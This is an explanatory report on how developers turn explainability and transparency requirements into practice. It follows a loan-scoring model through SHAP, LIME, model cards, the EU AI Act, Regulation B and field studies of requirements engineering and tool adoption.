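# How Developers Put Explainability and Transparency Requirements into Practice When Designing and Testing Algorithms

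## What do transparency and explainability mean for someone building an algorithm?

Laws, clients and company policies call for transparency and explainability in algorithms, especially those that help decide who gets a loan or a job. Transparency means making information about a system available, including its data, design, tests, limits and use. Explainability is the ability of a system, with any added tools, to give a particular audience reasons for its outputs that the audience can understand. A system can have one without the other. For example, a bank could publish the full code of its credit-scoring program without helping a rejected applicant understand the decision, or it could send every applicant a clear list of reasons without disclosing the data behind them.

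The algorithms discussed here are mostly models, which are formulas that a computer fits to past examples (this is called training) and then applies to new cases. A trained model may contain thousands of decision trees or millions of numbers, and even the person who trained it cannot tell by reading them why one applicant got a bad score. People call such a model a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) uses the term for both functions that are too complicated for anyone to comprehend and functions that their owners keep secret. Disclosing a function ends the secrecy but does little to make a complicated one easier to understand.

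One of two ways a developer can make an algorithm explainable is to build an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, that is simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. Rudin thinks no all-purpose definition of interpretability is possible, because what people can follow differs by field, but interpretable models are usually constrained in form. For example, a model may use only a few inputs, or its risk estimate may be prevented from falling as debts rise. Even a model with a simple form can be too large to follow. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can take in a weighted sum when hundreds of inputs contribute to each prediction.

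The other route is to keep the complicated model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. It can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the whole model. It can also be wrong, so people who use these methods worry about faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. In Rudin's example, a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so an explanation based on race could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well even though the model doesn't use race.

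### An unsettled vocabulary

Other authors use these words differently, sometimes in opposite senses. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, ties transparency to "what happened" in a system, explainability to "how" it reached a decision and interpretability to "why". In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues complain that the literature uses explainability and interpretability inconsistently. They link interpretability to "how" and explainability to "why", the reverse of NIST's usage. In a footnote to *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019), Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM Research say they treat the two terms as near synonyms.

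The meaning of "transparency" also varies. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a model is transparent, as opposed to a black box, if someone can understand its mechanism, so a decision tree that a bank keeps secret might qualify. For NIST, transparency concerns the information that reaches the people who deal with the system. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) observe that much of the machine-learning literature limits explainability to the reasons behind a model's decisions. They prefer a broader usage that includes facts about the model's data and performance. For financial supervisors, *Managing explanations* (2025), from the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output "can be explained to a human", without specifying who that human is.

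That last gap probably troubles developers most. What a system should explain depends on who is asking, and the people asking change as the work goes on.

### A loan model from first idea to release

Suppose a bank wants software that scores loan applications so that it can lend to creditworthy people. Creditworthiness can't be measured directly, so the team has to choose something measurable to predict instead. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the probability of missing a payment as an example, and notes that the team also chooses at this stage which inputs the model may use and which population it will score. A borrower who pays one instalment late and then repays everything counts as a failure under this target, but would count as a success if the bank predicted full repayment. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), based on six months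 of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, concludes that whether a project seems fair often has as much to do with how the team formulates the problem as with the resulting model. A manager needs a note of the target, the alternatives and the reasons for the choice in order to approve the project, and an auditor may need it years later because analysing the finished model won't recover that information.

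The developer next turns to the data, say ten years of the bank's own loans. The file shows who repaid, but only among applicants the bank accepted. Some of those it rejected would have repaid too, and a developer who inherits the file cannot see them. Someone has to write down where the records came from, what period they cover and what the team removed or filled in. Explanation methods can help a little here too. The IBM toolkit that Arya and colleagues describe includes one that summarises a dataset by picking out a few representative records.

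During training, the team compares types of model, tunes their settings, and chooses between an interpretable model and a black box. Most of the records worth keeping at this stage, such as the data and code versions and the rejected models, are for other developers. An auditor may care why the team dropped an input, particularly if it was an applicant's postcode.

More people need information about the model during testing. The developer wants to know where it fails and whether it relies on information it shouldn't use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. Accuracy figures don't reveal this kind of leak, but it becomes visible when an explanation lists the number among the reasons for a prediction. The same problem could arise with loan files if the collections department assigned reference numbers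 only to borrowers already in arrears. The manager is less concerned with single cases. Arya and colleagues suggest that a bank executive could use a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complex one, to check that the complex model's recommendations are generally based on defensible factors. The auditor will want to know the error rates for different groups of applicants and the level of predicted risk at which an application is refused.

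After release, people who had no part in building the model need explanations suited to their roles. In the scheme of Arya and colleagues, a loan officer who must confirm or overrule a recommendation can look at similar past applicants who got the same decision, while a rejected applicant gets a few factors to change before trying again. IBM's public demonstration of this idea, described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), uses data from the credit-scoring company FICO and explains one credit-approval model in three ways, to a developer, a loan officer and a bank customer. On the Bank of England's staff blog, Jung and Bracke (2019) make the same argument with the example of a mortgage customer who wants to know which of their characteristics led to a high interest rate. Engineers and managers also need explanations to trace odd behaviour in the running system, a use that *Beware of "Explanations"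 of AI* (2025) mentions alongside justifying outputs to customers.

Explanation software covers only part of this work. Paterakis and colleagues divide the work into six components, including the data, the set-up of the analysis, model quality and communication, and find that most methods address just one, the model's output. Developers have to cover much of the rest in documents. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) calls these documents a second strand of transparency, for people who did not take part in development.

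### Generalized additive models

If the bank takes the first route and wants a model that people can follow, one candidate is a generalized additive model. It is a sum of one curve per input:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

The constant $\beta_0$ is a starting score. Each $f_j$ is a curve that depends on a single input, such as income, debt, or the number of missed payments. The curves can bend to fit the data, which makes this model more flexible than a weighted sum, where every curve is a straight line. To explain one application, a loan officer reads the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds these heights to the starting score. This explanation is the model's own calculation, so it is faithful to the model. *DNAMite* (2024) uses "glass-box" for any model that a set of simple plots describes completely, which includes this one.

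In *InterpretML*, Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) released the Explainable Boosting Machine as part of an open-source Microsoft package. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes the model's explanations of individual predictions as exact.

The limit of a plain sum shows up in a toy version of the loan model, with only two inputs. Suppose the four kinds of applicant below are equally common, and the model predicts these probabilities of default:

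| | No missed payment | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 4% | 12% |
| High debt | 8% | 40% |

High debt adds 4 percentage points for an applicant with a clean record and 28 points for one who has missed a payment, so no sum of one debt curve and one payment curve can produce all four numbers. For yes-or-no outcomes, the sum is usually a log-odds score that a fixed formula converts into a probability, but the toy model is not additive on that scale either. Adding a term for the pair, $f_{12}(x_1, x_2)$, solves the problem, but then there is a surface to read instead of two separate curves.

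### SHAP

A bank that prefers a black-box model can still break down its outputs afterward using feature attribution, the general name for post-hoc explanations that give each input a number for its contribution to an output. SHAP, one such method, averages an input's contribution over all orders in which inputs could be added.

Take the applicant with high debt and a missed payment, whose predicted risk is 40%. The average prediction over all four kinds of applicant is 16%, so there are 24 points to divide between the two facts. Imagine learning the facts one at a time. Someone who knows only that debt is high would expect the average of 8% and 40%, which is 24%. Someone who knows only about the missed payment would expect the average of 12% and 40%, which is 26%. What each fact adds then depends on which comes first:

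| Order | High debt adds | Missed payment adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | 24 − 16 = 8 | 40 − 24 = 16 |
| Missed payment first | 40 − 26 = 14 | 26 − 16 = 10 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 11 | 13 |

The two averages sum to 24, as they should. With any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

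where $F$ is the full set of inputs, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out input $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction one would expect on knowing only the values in $S$. The bracket is what input $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs it is always one half, hence the simple averages in the table.

The rule comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that, among explanations in the form of a sum, it is the only one with three properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent input gets zero, and if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its contribution does not fall. The proof takes $v$ as given, but *Local Additive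 Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of $v$ also has consequences. In the toy example, if the starting point is an applicant with low debt and no missed payment, the contributions become 16 and 20.

Twenty inputs make more than a million groups, so software generally estimates the values. It often assumes that inputs vary independently. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023) warn that this assumption can distort the scores when inputs move together. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, a Bank of England working paper, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) estimated the same kind of values for a model of mortgage defaults, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

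According to the first table, paying off the debt would cut this applicant's predicted risk from 40% to 12%, a drop of 28 points. The 11 points for debt do not measure this effect. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs the 28-point figure, which comes from a different kind of explanation called a counterfactual. A counterfactual identifies a small change in the inputs that would alter the decision.

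### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, is also a feature attribution method. It fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case. For a loan application the steps are these:

1. Make many variants of the application, each of which keeps some of the applicant's values and changes others. (For a text, a variant is the same text with some words missing.)
2. Run the black box on every variant and note its prediction.
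3. Give each variant a weight according to how closely it resembles the real application.
4. Fit a weighted sum of a few inputs to those predictions, so that errors on close variants count for more than errors on distant ones.

The coefficients from the last step are the explanation. They might show that, around this applicant, the missed payment pushes the predicted risk up and a long spell in the same job pulls it down. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that makes

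$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

as small as possible while using no more than a set number of inputs. Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ the real application, $z$ a variant and $z'$ a list of which original values the variant keeps. $D$ measures distance, and $\sigma$, which the developer picks, decides how quickly the weight falls off.

The method requires only the ability to query the model, not access to its internals. It also takes fairly little computation. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants of the case, although explaining each prediction from an image classifier took about ten minutes. They concede that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that represents it faithfully.

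SHAP and LIME are more closely related than their descriptions suggest. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression in step four returns the SHAP values if the variants are weighted in one particular way and the number of inputs isn't limited. One of the standard ways to estimate SHAP values uses this regression.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A datasheet, one of three kinds of document that recur in this field, records in a structured form how a dataset was collected, what it contains and what it should be used for. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. Their questions range from why the dataset was created to how it will be maintained. They wanted creators to read the questions before collecting any data and to answer them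 personally rather than automate the answers, because much of the purpose was to make creators reflect.

A model card is a short, structured document that describes a model's intended use, data, test results and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections. It would give test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of traits, such as age and sex. The card for the loan model would state the refusal threshold and might warn against using the score for mortgages.

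System cards were introduced because a product often combines several models, and a model card for each does not describe what they do together. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) presented a pilot for the ranking of posts on Instagram, with ordinary users among its intended readers. Developers of large language models, which generate text, have since used the term for a long report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a released AI system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, acknowledges both model cards and the earlier kind of system card in a footnote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, according to the forum commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, which calls it a "model card".

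## What do laws and clients demand, and how does that become a testable requirement?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and sets its most detailed duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications and credit scoring that can prevent someone from getting a loan. Under the Act, the company that develops such a system is a provider and the organisation that uses it is a deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

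### What the AI Act asks of developers

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must write technical documentation that lets the authorities judge whether it complies. *Annex IV*, which the European Commission publishes online alongside *Article 11*, lists the minimum contents. These include the system's purpose, its version and its links to other software. The provider must also cover the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data, and signed and dated test reports. Under the amended Article 11, smaller companies may provide all this in a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. The documentation is intended for regulators and the bodies that certify products, and Article 11 does not require a bank to show it to a rejected applicant.

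Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can later trace how it ran and when it may have posed a risk. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A log of times, inputs and scores would probably satisfy Article 12, but it would not show why an applicant got a particular score.

The duty closest to explainability is in *Article 13*, which requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. These must cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", and the article gives no criteria for when that is. The appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, *Transparency and Provision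 of Information*, links explainability techniques to several points of Article 13. The article itself mentions none, so a provider could try to comply with SHAP scores, an interpretable model or a well-written manual.

*Article 86*, also in the European Commission's online edition, is the only one of the four provisions that gives a right to the person whose case the system helped decide. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer, in this case the bank, must answer. The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify who judges whether an explanation is clear. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer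 organisation BEUC, proposes that the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Data protection law already provides it for some fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an Austrian credit assessment that the person assessed can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The court added that a complex formula is not enough.

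A bank that buys its scoring model cannot answer applicants without the developer's help, so the bank's legal duty becomes a client demand on the developer. Further up the supply chain, the amended Act requires a provider and the suppliers of its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of open-source components are mostly exempt. The Act doesn't specify the contract's wording, and a clause saying only that "the model shall be explainable" would leave the supplier's developers to work out what that requires.

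### When the duties apply

Articles 11 to 13 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them that July. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The preamble attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the leasing industry's trade body, states that systems for judging a person's creditworthiness are high-risk. The 2027 date therefore applies to the loan model.

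It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The postponement covers only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the Act's general start date still applies to it. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave that date as 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that it has not changed. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in service when the high-risk rules start, until their design is significantly changed. Read literally, that exempts every scoring system a bank uses today, so an applicant who invokes Article 86 before December 2027 may not succeed.

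The exemption also creates an incentive to launch early. A bank that puts its model into service in November 2027 and doesn't change the design would have no duties under Articles 11 to 13. The exemption has no end date, except for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not say how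 or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary also lets the lender choose how to pick the reasons. For example, the lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with everyone who applied or with people who only just passed. These methods suit traditional scorecards, which add up points for each factor, but lenders face the same choice with any model, and it can change the reasons listed in the letter.

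In the toy loan model with two inputs, a bank that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20% would refuse only one of the four kinds of applicant: those with high debt and a missed payment, whose risk is 40%. When this applicant is compared with the average of all applicants, SHAP attributes 13 points of the added risk to the missed payment and 11 to the debt. The accepted applicants closest to the limit also have a missed payment, but their debt is low and their risk is 12%. Compared with them, the refused applicant differs only in debt, which accounts for the whole gap of 28 points. A lender using the first comparison would therefore put the missed payment first in its letter, while a lender using the second would leave it out.

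### What the standards add

In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability. It describes what different groups may want from explanations and which methods could serve them at each stage of a system's life. ISO/IEC 12792, a standard published the same year, is a taxonomy of the information people might need about an AI system. Both can help a team choose methods and agree on terms, but neither sets a level of understanding that an explanation has to produce.

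Following them doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act either. The Act gives that effect to "harmonised" European standards once the EU has listed them in its Official Journal. The late arrival of these standards helped delay the high-risk duties. The European Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, and these might clarify what "sufficiently transparent" means.

For the loan model, the duties come to this:

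| Provision | Who must act | Who gets the information | Applies from | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11, Annex IV | Provider | Authorities and certifiers | 2 December 2027 | How much detail is enough |
| Article 12 | Provider | Whoever reads the logs | 2 December 2027 | Whether to log reasons for outputs |
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | Explanation method; how well staff must understand |
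| Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | 2 August 2026, but see the exemption for existing systems | Method, deadline, test of clarity |
| Regulation B (US) | Lender | Refused applicant | In force | How to select the reasons |

Regulation B is the most concrete of these texts because it sets a time limit and bans one kind of uninformative answer. A lender could still comply without checking whether applicants understand its letters.

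### Audience, context and aspect

In software engineering, a requirement is a checkable statement of what a system must do or be like. Explainability usually counts as a non-functional requirement because it constrains how a system works instead of adding a function. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of an explainability requirement to a 2019 paper by Köhl and colleagues, who noticed that people often demanded explainability without making clear what they meant. The 2019 definition is a template in which a system S must be explainable to a target group G, in a context C, with respect to an aspect Y of X, the thing that needs explaining.

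For the loan model, G could be applicants who were refused a loan, C the moment they read the bank's letter, X the refusal and Y the reasons for it. If G is instead the bank's auditors, C might be a yearly review, X the whole model and Y its error rates for different groups. The bank's policy might use the single word "explainable" for both cases, but the developers would have to build something quite different for each.

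Chazette and colleagues objected that the 2019 definition doesn't specify what the system has to explain. Their 2021 version adds an explainer, which need not be the system itself, and information that enables the audience to understand. Balasubramaniam and colleagues later reduced both definitions to four questions: who needs the explanation, what it is about, in what situation they need it, and who or what provides it. None of these covers how well the audience has to understand, which a tester also needs to know because otherwise any explanation would pass.

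### Finding out what people need explained

The blanks are hard to fill in if nobody on the team knows what the audience wants. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026) tried out standard methods with eight practitioners at Daimler Truck. ("RE" stands for requirements engineering, the work of finding, writing and checking requirements.) Most were engineers, and they worked on the company's driver-assistance feature, Active Side Guard Assist.

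The study had three steps, and at each step three groups used different methods. To collect requirements, one group held interviews, another brainstormed and a third used task analysis, which breaks a job into its parts. The researchers and participants merged the results into one document. The participants then regrouped to write up the requirements, and later to check them. They thought aloud as they worked and discussed the difficulties together afterwards.

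The problems began at the first step, where participants in different roles had different ideas of what an explanation was and produced vague or conflicting requirements. The brainstorming group drifted toward familiar topics such as performance and safety. The task analysis group couldn't work out where in a workflow an explanation belonged.

These are preliminary results from one company, and only two or three people tried each method. The study didn't compare explainability with another hard-to-measure quality, such as ease of use, so it can't show that explainability is unusually difficult. It does show that experienced engineers got stuck on a system they knew, but no truck drivers took part to say what they wanted explained.

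Access to users doesn't solve the problem by itself, as Sporsem and colleagues found when they followed a development team in Norway for 18 months. They observed clinicians for 73 hours, sat in on ten team meetings and interviewed the developers eight times. The team's model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists usually diagnose it confidently only when a child is one or two years old, and they rely heavily on tacit knowledge.

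The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the model. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. So the team gave them a version that showed only a risk score, hoping the lack of explanation would prompt questions. The first infant's score was 1%, and the clinicians agreed with it and shrugged.

The second infant also got 1%, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, whom the study calls Hanne, asked whether she could see what the model had detected in the video. The developers then spent three days watching the clinicians work and saw three of them disagree about another infant. One replayed a ten-second clip several times, pointing and hardly speaking, until her two colleagues saw the signs too.

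This gave the developers the idea for a graph showing the model's risk score for every five seconds of video. It was ready by the third infant, whose overall risk was 8%. The graph rose near the end, so Hanne and a colleague replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which on its own usually means nothing. The graph breaks the same model's output into smaller pieces, without feature attribution. The team had expected to need methods like SHAP and LIME, and its specialist in explanation methods was surprised that the clinicians didn't ask for such detail. One data scientist admitted that the developers had projected their own wishes onto the users.

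Sporsem and colleagues call this an evaluative requirement. It specifies what evidence a system must show, and what users must be able to do with that evidence, so that they can compare the output with their own judgment. A loan officer who has to confirm or overrule a score might similarly want a way to jump from the score to the bank statements behind it.

The result calls for caution because the study covered only nine infants and one group of three clinicians. Two of the paper's authors had also been informants, and the hospital and the university may profit from the system. The clinicians saw each score only after deciding on treatment, so the study doesn't show whether the graph improves decisions. It measured acceptance, which can be misplaced. For the eighth infant, the model gave a risk of 76% while the clinicians thought the risk was low, and Hanne first wondered what she had missed.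 She did a further assessment, on which the infant scored poorly, and the clinicians decided to watch the child more closely. That may have been good medicine, but Sporsem and colleagues warn that users who can inspect outputs in this way may come to believe the model reasons as they do, when they know nothing about how it works.

An industrial case study from 2025 seems to support interviews instead. It compared them with focus groups and surveys, and found that interviews yielded the most distinct explanation needs for the time spent. But it didn't test observation, so it doesn't show whether interviews are better than what worked in Norway. Some of the needs people report may also be unreliable. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "why-not mentality", in which users say yes to an explanation because they don't think of the drawbacks, such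 as a cluttered screen. For expert users with tacit skills, watching them use a prototype is probably better. Loan applicants can't be observed for 18 months, so interviews with people recently refused may have to suffice.

### Writing the requirement down

Once a team knows what its audience needs, it has to put those needs into words, which caused new problems at Daimler Truck. Participants who wrote structured sentences produced requirements that overlapped with fairness and accountability, and were unsure how to make them measurable. Use case diagrams, which show who does what with a system, had no good place for a quality that affects every function. A graph of goals and the conflicts between them helped people reason about trade-offs but was hard to manage.

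Obaidi and colleagues developed a guideline to make requirements easier to write. They screened 70 papers, kept eight that dealt directly with the quality of requirements, and interviewed three software developers. From these sources they drew 24 candidate properties of a good requirement, which they cut to 21. Twenty practitioners then rated each property and picked the five most important and the five least important. The final guideline includes ten properties: unambiguity, clarity, understandability, verifiability, readability, structuredness, singularity, objectivity, terminological clarity and completeness. Each comes with an instruction. For verifiability, the writer should specify measurable criteria and avoid words like "user-friendly". For singularity, the writer should put separate goals into separate requirements. For completeness, the writer should state who acts, what triggers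 the action, what the system does and what should result.

They also built a tool in which a language model drafts a requirement, scores it on the ten properties and suggests fixes. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand with the guideline and then three with the tool. The average time per requirement fell 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Everyone worked by hand first, so practice could explain part of the gain. The estimate is also imprecise, and the true saving could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

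Eighteen software developers then compared the two sets of requirements and found no significant difference in writing quality or ease of implementation. In direct comparisons of ease of implementation, they preferred the tool's version 124 times and the manual version 107 times, with 93 ties. A study this small could miss a real difference in quality. It also used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model might well do better.

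One of the tool's weakest outputs was a requirement for in-app explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It was vague in much the same way as a demand for "transparency", because it didn't specify which parts of the interface were confusing, when the explanations should appear or how to check that they worked.

Obaidi and colleagues deliberately left correctness and suitability for the audience out of the guideline because nobody can judge them from the text alone. Survey participants had ranked correctness, meaning that the requirement matches what people need, among the most important properties. Leaving both out is sensible in a writing aid, but the audience is the first thing Köhl and colleagues wanted a requirement to name, and a sentence could satisfy all ten properties in the guideline while requiring an explanation that no applicant could use.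 The tasks also came from app reviews, where a poor explanation does less harm than it does in lending or medicine.

Poorly worded requirements cause problems later, when someone has to check the finished system. The Daimler Truck participants often ended up discussing whether a requirement was clearly phrased instead of whether the explanation would help anyone. Those who checked compliance with regulations struggled with abstract legal terms and had no lawyer to ask. They also faced a conflict between transparency and confidentiality that the wording of their requirements did not resolve.

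### The loan model, from a slogan to a test

If the bank's policy says that "the system shall be transparent", a developer could publish the code or write to applicants, and a tester would have no grounds for rejecting either. Filling in the 2019 definition gives a more specific requirement, that the scoring system must be explainable to refused applicants, when they read the bank's letter, with respect to the reasons for the refusal. But a letter that says only "credit history" might still meet it.

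The laws supply some of the missing content. Article 86 asks for the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision, and the commentary on Regulation B suggests a maximum of four reasons. An applicant who wants to try again also needs a counterfactual. With separate goals in separate statements, the bank might arrive at this:

1. When the bank refuses a loan because of the score, its letter lists up to four inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk most, with the value the bank holds for each.
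2. The letter says whether a member of staff reviewed the case before the refusal.
3. The letter gives one change that the applicant could still make and that would bring the predicted risk below the refusal limit, or says that there is none.
4. The bank sends the letter within five working days of the refusal.
5. Before release, 50 people who have applied for a loan in the past two years and have never worked in finance each read a letter about an invented refusal. At least 45 of them correctly name the main reason and pick, out of four options, the change that would have led to approval.

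In the toy model, the letter would mention the missed payment and the high debt. It would suggest paying off the debt, since the applicant can't undo a missed payment. A program can check most of this. To test the third requirement, it changes the input, reruns the model and checks whether the application now passes.

The fifth requirement is the pass mark. Suppose the bank wants at least 80% of applicants to understand the letter. If 40 of 50 test readers understand it, the result is exactly 80%, but with so few readers the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. If the true share were 80%, 45 or more of the 50 would understand the letter only about 5% of the time, so a score of 45 is good evidence that the true share is higher. With a pass mark of 45, however, a letter that 85% of applicants would understand fails nearly four times out of five. The bank can recruit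 more readers or accept a weaker guarantee. No law specifies which, and the bank also chose the 80% target and the five working days itself.

Even this version leaves a lot untested. A reader who correctly repeats that debt was the main reason passes even if debt didn't drive the score, so faithfulness needs separate tests. The first requirement also doesn't say which applicants to compare with when ranking the inputs, so both of the letters that Regulation B permits would satisfy it. The third requirement is safer because the program checks the suggested change against the model. But if the bank retrains the model before the applicant returns with the debt paid off, the new version may refuse them again.

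The test readers haven't just been refused a loan, so they may be calmer and more patient than the people who will get the real letters. The five readers allowed to fail could also all be people who read the bank's language poorly. A separate pass mark for that group would reveal this but would require a larger test.

The test also doesn't measure whether people can use an explanation to challenge a decision, which is what BEUC wants. Under the first requirement, the letter shows the values the bank holds, so an applicant could in principle notice that the bank has recorded someone else's missed payment. To find out whether people do notice, the bank could invent a personal history for each reader, put a wrong value in half of the letters and count how many readers object.

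## Do explainability tools enter development workflows?

To write a refusal letter like the bank's, someone has to work out which inputs raised the applicant's predicted risk. LIME has been available for this since 2016 and SHAP since 2017, but whether developers use them depends a good deal on what counts as use. One data scientist at the bank might run SHAP once, find the chart confusing and never run it again. Another might run it whenever the model behaves oddly. The risk department might require a report on a model's most important inputs before releasing it. The bank might also show the results to loan officers or applicants.

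Survey researchers can count all four of these levels of use (tried once, used in debugging, required before release, shown to users) as adoption, which makes them easy to confuse. An engineer's habit of debugging with SHAP may disappear when that engineer changes jobs, while a release requirement stays in place. If only engineers see a tool's output, applicants get no reasons from it.

### Early reports of debugging and improvisation

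*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with about fifty people at some thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why their models did badly on certain inputs, and they hoped explanations would help. One, whose model had 60 input variables, wondered whether five would do just as well.

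The other thirty or so described how their organisations, or ones they advised, had deployed explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in the field, and about half were academic or non-profit. They were probably more interested in explainability than a typical employer of data scientists.

Even in this group, explanations seldom reached anyone outside the organization. The paper lists eight examples of deployed uses, six of which relied on feature attribution. Machine-learning engineers looked at the explanations in five of the eight, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators did so in the other three. None of the examples involved showing an explanation to the person the decision was about.

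The interviewees had practical reasons for this. Explanations often disagreed with the judgment of domain experts, which organisations treated as the truth, and the model had sometimes learned a correlation that wasn't causal. An engineer can use such a disagreement to look for problems in the model, but a customer would only see a strange explanation. Some explanations also took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could help an outsider reconstruct private data.

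Regulation required financial firms to put every model through a strict internal audit by risk and legal staff before release. Data scientists saw explanations as a way to show these reviewers that a model was sound, for example by checking that a small change in an input didn't cause a large jump in the output. But the people who described this audit came from the group that did not yet use explanation tools, even though their firms already required models to be justified.

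Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners, including 17 data scientists and machine-learning engineers, from 20 companies. They recruited through acquaintances and referrals, inviting people who had dealt with interpretability problems or had to communicate a model's results to others. Many participants had experimented with LIME and SHAP, and they were often uneasy about these tools. A principal data scientist in finance said that LIME gave very different results from one run to the next. (LIME creates variants of a case at random, so its results can change between runs.) SHAP was more consistent, but the same person wasn't sure that it was consistent enough.

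Much of what these practitioners did to understand their models required neither tool. They built test cases with domain experts and checked that the model handled them sensibly. They ranked the inputs by importance and asked whether the ranking was plausible. One consultant found that the top inputs were usually banal, but that the business might learn something from the fifth or sixth. At a major bank, data scientists and compliance staff wrote a "model white paper" before the model existed. It explained each planned input and why using it posed no legal risk, which made it easier to win over the compliance team later.

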